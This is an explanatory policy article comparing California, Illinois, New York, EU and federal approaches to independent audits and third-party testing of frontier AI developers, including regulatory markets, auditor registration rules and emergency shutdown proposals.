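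The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that.

SB 53 does make a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework says that outsiders will test every new model and the developer skips a test, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the stricter tier. A developer can also openly withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

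The law also gives officials some information about models that never reach a customer. By default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A sector regulator would not normally receive such a summary. But the developer writes it, no outsider has to check it, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

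SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Anyone assessing a model's catastrophic risk under the law therefore has to determine what the model adds to existing sources. Critics and supporters of model testing disagree about this same comparison.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require annual independent audits of covered developers' safety practices. The law uses the same thresholds as SB 53. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with that framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according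 to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

Accounts differ on whether New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a requirement comparable to Illinois's. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the act requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent to the Illinois requirement in New York or California.

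TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would require "private actors to make highly subjective determinations". The strength of this objection depends on what a developer has promised. An auditor can establish fairly objectively whether a company tested a model for weapons risks before releasing it, but whether the company took "appropriate" precautions afterwards is much more subjective. Developers could make audits less subjective by writing precise commitments, but these are easier to break, so developers have a reason to stay vague.

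A more basic weakness of the design is that Illinois has in effect required an honest check of whether each company follows its own rules, even if those rules are weak. If a framework sets a dangerously high threshold for delaying a release, an auditor could still confirm that the company had followed it perfectly.

It is also unclear how much of the report the state will see. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the public will get a redacted summary, while the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will get the full report. Hunton's description suggests that officials may get the redacted version too. If so, they could struggle to judge whether the developer had removed something important.

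OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which the state House passed unanimously. The same day, OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market. Developers are unlikely to give up that much business to avoid an audit, so a few states can set rules that affect the whole country.

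### What is a regulatory market?

SB 53 and SB 315 leave most of the rule-writing to developers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed an alternative in 2019 called a regulatory market. It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of harm.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that result.
3. Each company must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which.
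4. The government checks the private regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Unlike an auditor, a private regulator in this scheme also writes the detailed rules its clients must follow and can penalise clients that break them. Hadfield and Clark expected private regulators to adapt their methods faster than a legislature could, while competing to find cheaper ways of meeting the government's goal.

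The scheme works best when the government can measure the result. For driverless cars, officials could count crashes per million miles and compare one private regulator's clients with another's. They can't do this for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator's clients would cause a disaster once in 50 years on average, and a bad one's once in 25. After five years, the good regulator would have about a 90% chance of a clean record and the bad one about 82%, so the government could easily renew the wrong licence.

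For catastrophic risks, officials would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods, including how they elicit dangerous abilities from models and how often a second team gets the same result. The government would need much of the expertise it had hoped private regulators would supply. The scheme would also have to keep competing private regulators from becoming lenient.

### California regulates auditors before requiring audits

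California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market and became much weaker while moving through the legislature, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits. The sponsors later reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

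The bill had changed again by the summer of 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced" standards for going beyond it. The commission could also have run voluntary pilot programmes to test its standards. Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

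The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how to designate IVOs. It has no commission, state-written safety standards, pilot programmes or special protection from lawsuits. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. IVOs may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

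SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. A developer might still hire one to reassure customers or to have evidence for a court. Dropping the legal protection was probably wise while the tests are so uncertain, because a developer could otherwise have used a leniently granted certificate as a defense against people its model had harmed. But it also removed the main reason for a reluctant developer to hire an IVO.

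The companion law applies to a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody will be able to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from January 2029 without registering with the state. Auditors can't assess their own work, or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't use anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the work being audited. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

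AB 1405 requires auditors to report any gaps in the evidence or access they received. They must give this report to the company they audited, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration after receiving notice and a chance to correct the problem.

Both laws define a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 also included checks of whether a model itself met minimum safety requirements. Under the final wording, a test of whether a model can break into a network may not count as a covered audit, so the people running it might not have to register. But the laws are not limited to frontier models, so an IVO could assess the hospital's assistant or the bank's lending tool as well as the model behind them.

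In 2025, the Business Software Alliance opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was immature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes its complaint that the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. The enacted law deals with professional conduct but does little about the shortage of tests and money.

California has therefore begun to set up an auditing profession before requiring developers to use it. Anthropic recommended much the same approach in 2024, and the Assembly committee quoted its proposal. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that the two laws may set only minimum requirements.

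Newsom brought the deadlines forward in an executive order on September 18. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". That year may mostly be spent preparing for audits, since the Illinois requirement starts in 2028.

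### What would California's November report add?

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including the option of having outsiders verify developers' safety filings. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), an IVO would decide whether the standards for this verification were adequate. An IVO that wanted more clients might then accept a weak standard.

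The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state set the baseline itself. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in November with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Major developers would have to have their models tested independently during training and development as well as at release. Licensed IVOs would write test procedures based on the state's standards and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

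The report comes closer to a regulatory market than any enacted American law.

| Design | Does government set the required result? | Does it approve the assessors? | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, for those that want IVO status | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Yes |
| California's November report | Yes, through baseline standards | Yes | Yes |

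However, the report also suggests that the state consider assigning IVOs to developers, which would reduce the competition Hadfield and Clark wanted.

The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer would have to obey at once but could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The order could not recall copies of a model whose weights were already public.

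Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Johnson reports that a surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for a public computing facility.

None of this is law. California legislators could introduce new bills starting December 7, but Newsom leaves office in January. During the campaign, his successor, Xavier Becerra, supported funding the computing facility. Johnson doesn't report Becerra's views on compulsory audits.

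### Pledges and proposals in Washington

Federal policy on outside assessment of frontier developers still relies on voluntary agreements. The White House accord of September 2026 carries no legal penalties, but California's SB 53 might give its promise of outside assessment some force in that state. The law bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed an outsider had approved its controls could be breaking it.

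The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require assessments for a few very large companies, though a redraft reported in November may change its terms. The American AI Security Act would instead assign testing to a government agency.

Anthropic's June framework gives the most detail of any of the federal proposals on what an evaluator would do. The developer would publish a report at least every six months on the four risks the framework covers. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, test the developer's most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review covering the quality of the developer's reasoning, whether the redactions hid anything important, and any disagreements with the report's conclusions.

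One of several options Anthropic offers for what should happen next would let a government agency seek fines, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could allow the agency to act on only two grounds. The first is a listed violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or too little time for the evaluation. The second is a finding of a significant risk of catastrophe, which would have to come from the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation, not from the agency's own assessment.

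That limit would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would give private evaluators great influence. If an evaluator wrongly found a dangerous model acceptable, and the paperwork was in order, the agency might have no grounds to act. A careful evaluator's negative finding could cost a developer billions of dollars, so developers would have even more reason to seek lenient ones. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high.

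### Should the testers work for the government?

Most of the laws and bills rely on private assessors, at least for now. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the evaluator's whole job, and says such an agency could eventually "supplement or even substitute for" private evaluators.

Supporters of private assessors often cite the assessors' expertise. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that California needs qualified independent auditors partly because the state has limited resources and expertise to do the work itself. That argument is reasonable for a state agency that has never tested a frontier model, but much weaker for the UK AI Security Institute, which has built some of the hardest cyber tests in use.

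Government testers have a clearer advantage in national security. They can design tests using classified knowledge of how attackers work and share the results with intelligence agencies. Private testers can obtain security clearances, but an American state can't grant them. An IVO designated by California could therefore check a developer's records or run unclassified tests, but would need federal help to find out whether a model had reproduced a classified attack method.

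Private assessors may hire staff and change their methods faster than a public body can. There is little evidence that they finish tests sooner, though, because the developer's timetable often matters more. SecureBio had to narrow its tests of OpenAI's Astra model, and the UK institute's findings on the model came out only after its release. A law that guaranteed enough time for testing before release would help both kinds of tester more than a law that chose between them.

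Accountability is harder to compare. Unlike private assessors, public employees do not need the developer as a client, and courts and legislators can question their decisions. But a government can treat a company unfairly for political reasons, or refuse to pay for tests whose results it does not want. In June, a sudden federal export ban covered two of Anthropic's models. The company wants agencies to apply the same standards to every developer and courts to review the agencies' decisions quickly.

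Governments could have public testers run the classified tests and repeat a sample of the private ones, while licensed auditors do the slower work of reading records and interviewing staff. Officials who had tested some models would also be better able to judge which auditors deserved a licence.

### What happens after a bad result?

Except in the EU, officials generally have little power under current law to act on a bad test result alone.

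| Design | Who sees the result | What can follow | What it leaves to other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model | Supervision of most products built on the model |
| California SB 53 | The public sees summaries, and the state sees summaries about internal use | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law or the developer's framework | Duties and lawsuits under other laws |
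| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The audited company | Nothing automatic for the company, but auditors can lose their status | Any duty to be audited, and decisions about liability |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public sees a summary, and state officials receive a report | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Rules on particular uses of AI |
| White House accord | Whoever the company chooses, since it need not publish | No legal penalty | All existing law |
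| Anthropic's June framework | The public sees the evaluator's review | Fines or a block on further releases, depending on the option chosen | Lawsuits and state laws on other AI issues |
| California's November report | State regulators see unredacted findings | A shutdown in an emergency | California's other AI laws |

In Illinois, a developer with a lax framework could accurately report that its model helps with cyberattacks and release it anyway. But publicity might change the company's mind, and the report could become evidence in a later lawsuit.

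The state frontier laws also do little for the hospital and the bank. These laws, including Illinois's, concern catastrophic risks such as a model helping the attacker, so they don't require a developer to tell the hospital's supplier how often its model misreads second-language text. National Law Review contrasts them with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which attached duties to systems, like the bank's lending tool, that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit.

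### Which state laws would a federal law replace?

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also overrides rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that Californian cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, so that developers don't face different rules in each place.

Developers make a similar case for a single national law, but the state laws are not yet very different. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model using the same training-compute threshold, and a company can often satisfy all three laws by following the strictest. Costs would rise if each state required its own tests. SB 813 addresses this by directing California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. States could avoid much duplication this way without help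 from Congress.

The effect of preempting state laws depends on what Congress would put in their place. The narrow preemption that Anthropic proposed in June would require a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and courts would resolve any doubt in favour of the states. Under those terms, Illinois might lose its annual audit of frontier developers but would keep its laws on discrimination in hiring or lending. In Zvi's view, the draft bill that leaked in October did not offer a strong enough federal regime.

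If Congress cancelled Illinois's audit requirement in 2027 but gave a federal agency three years to write its own rules, neither Illinois nor the federal government would require developers to undergo audits until 2030. Legislators could prevent this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
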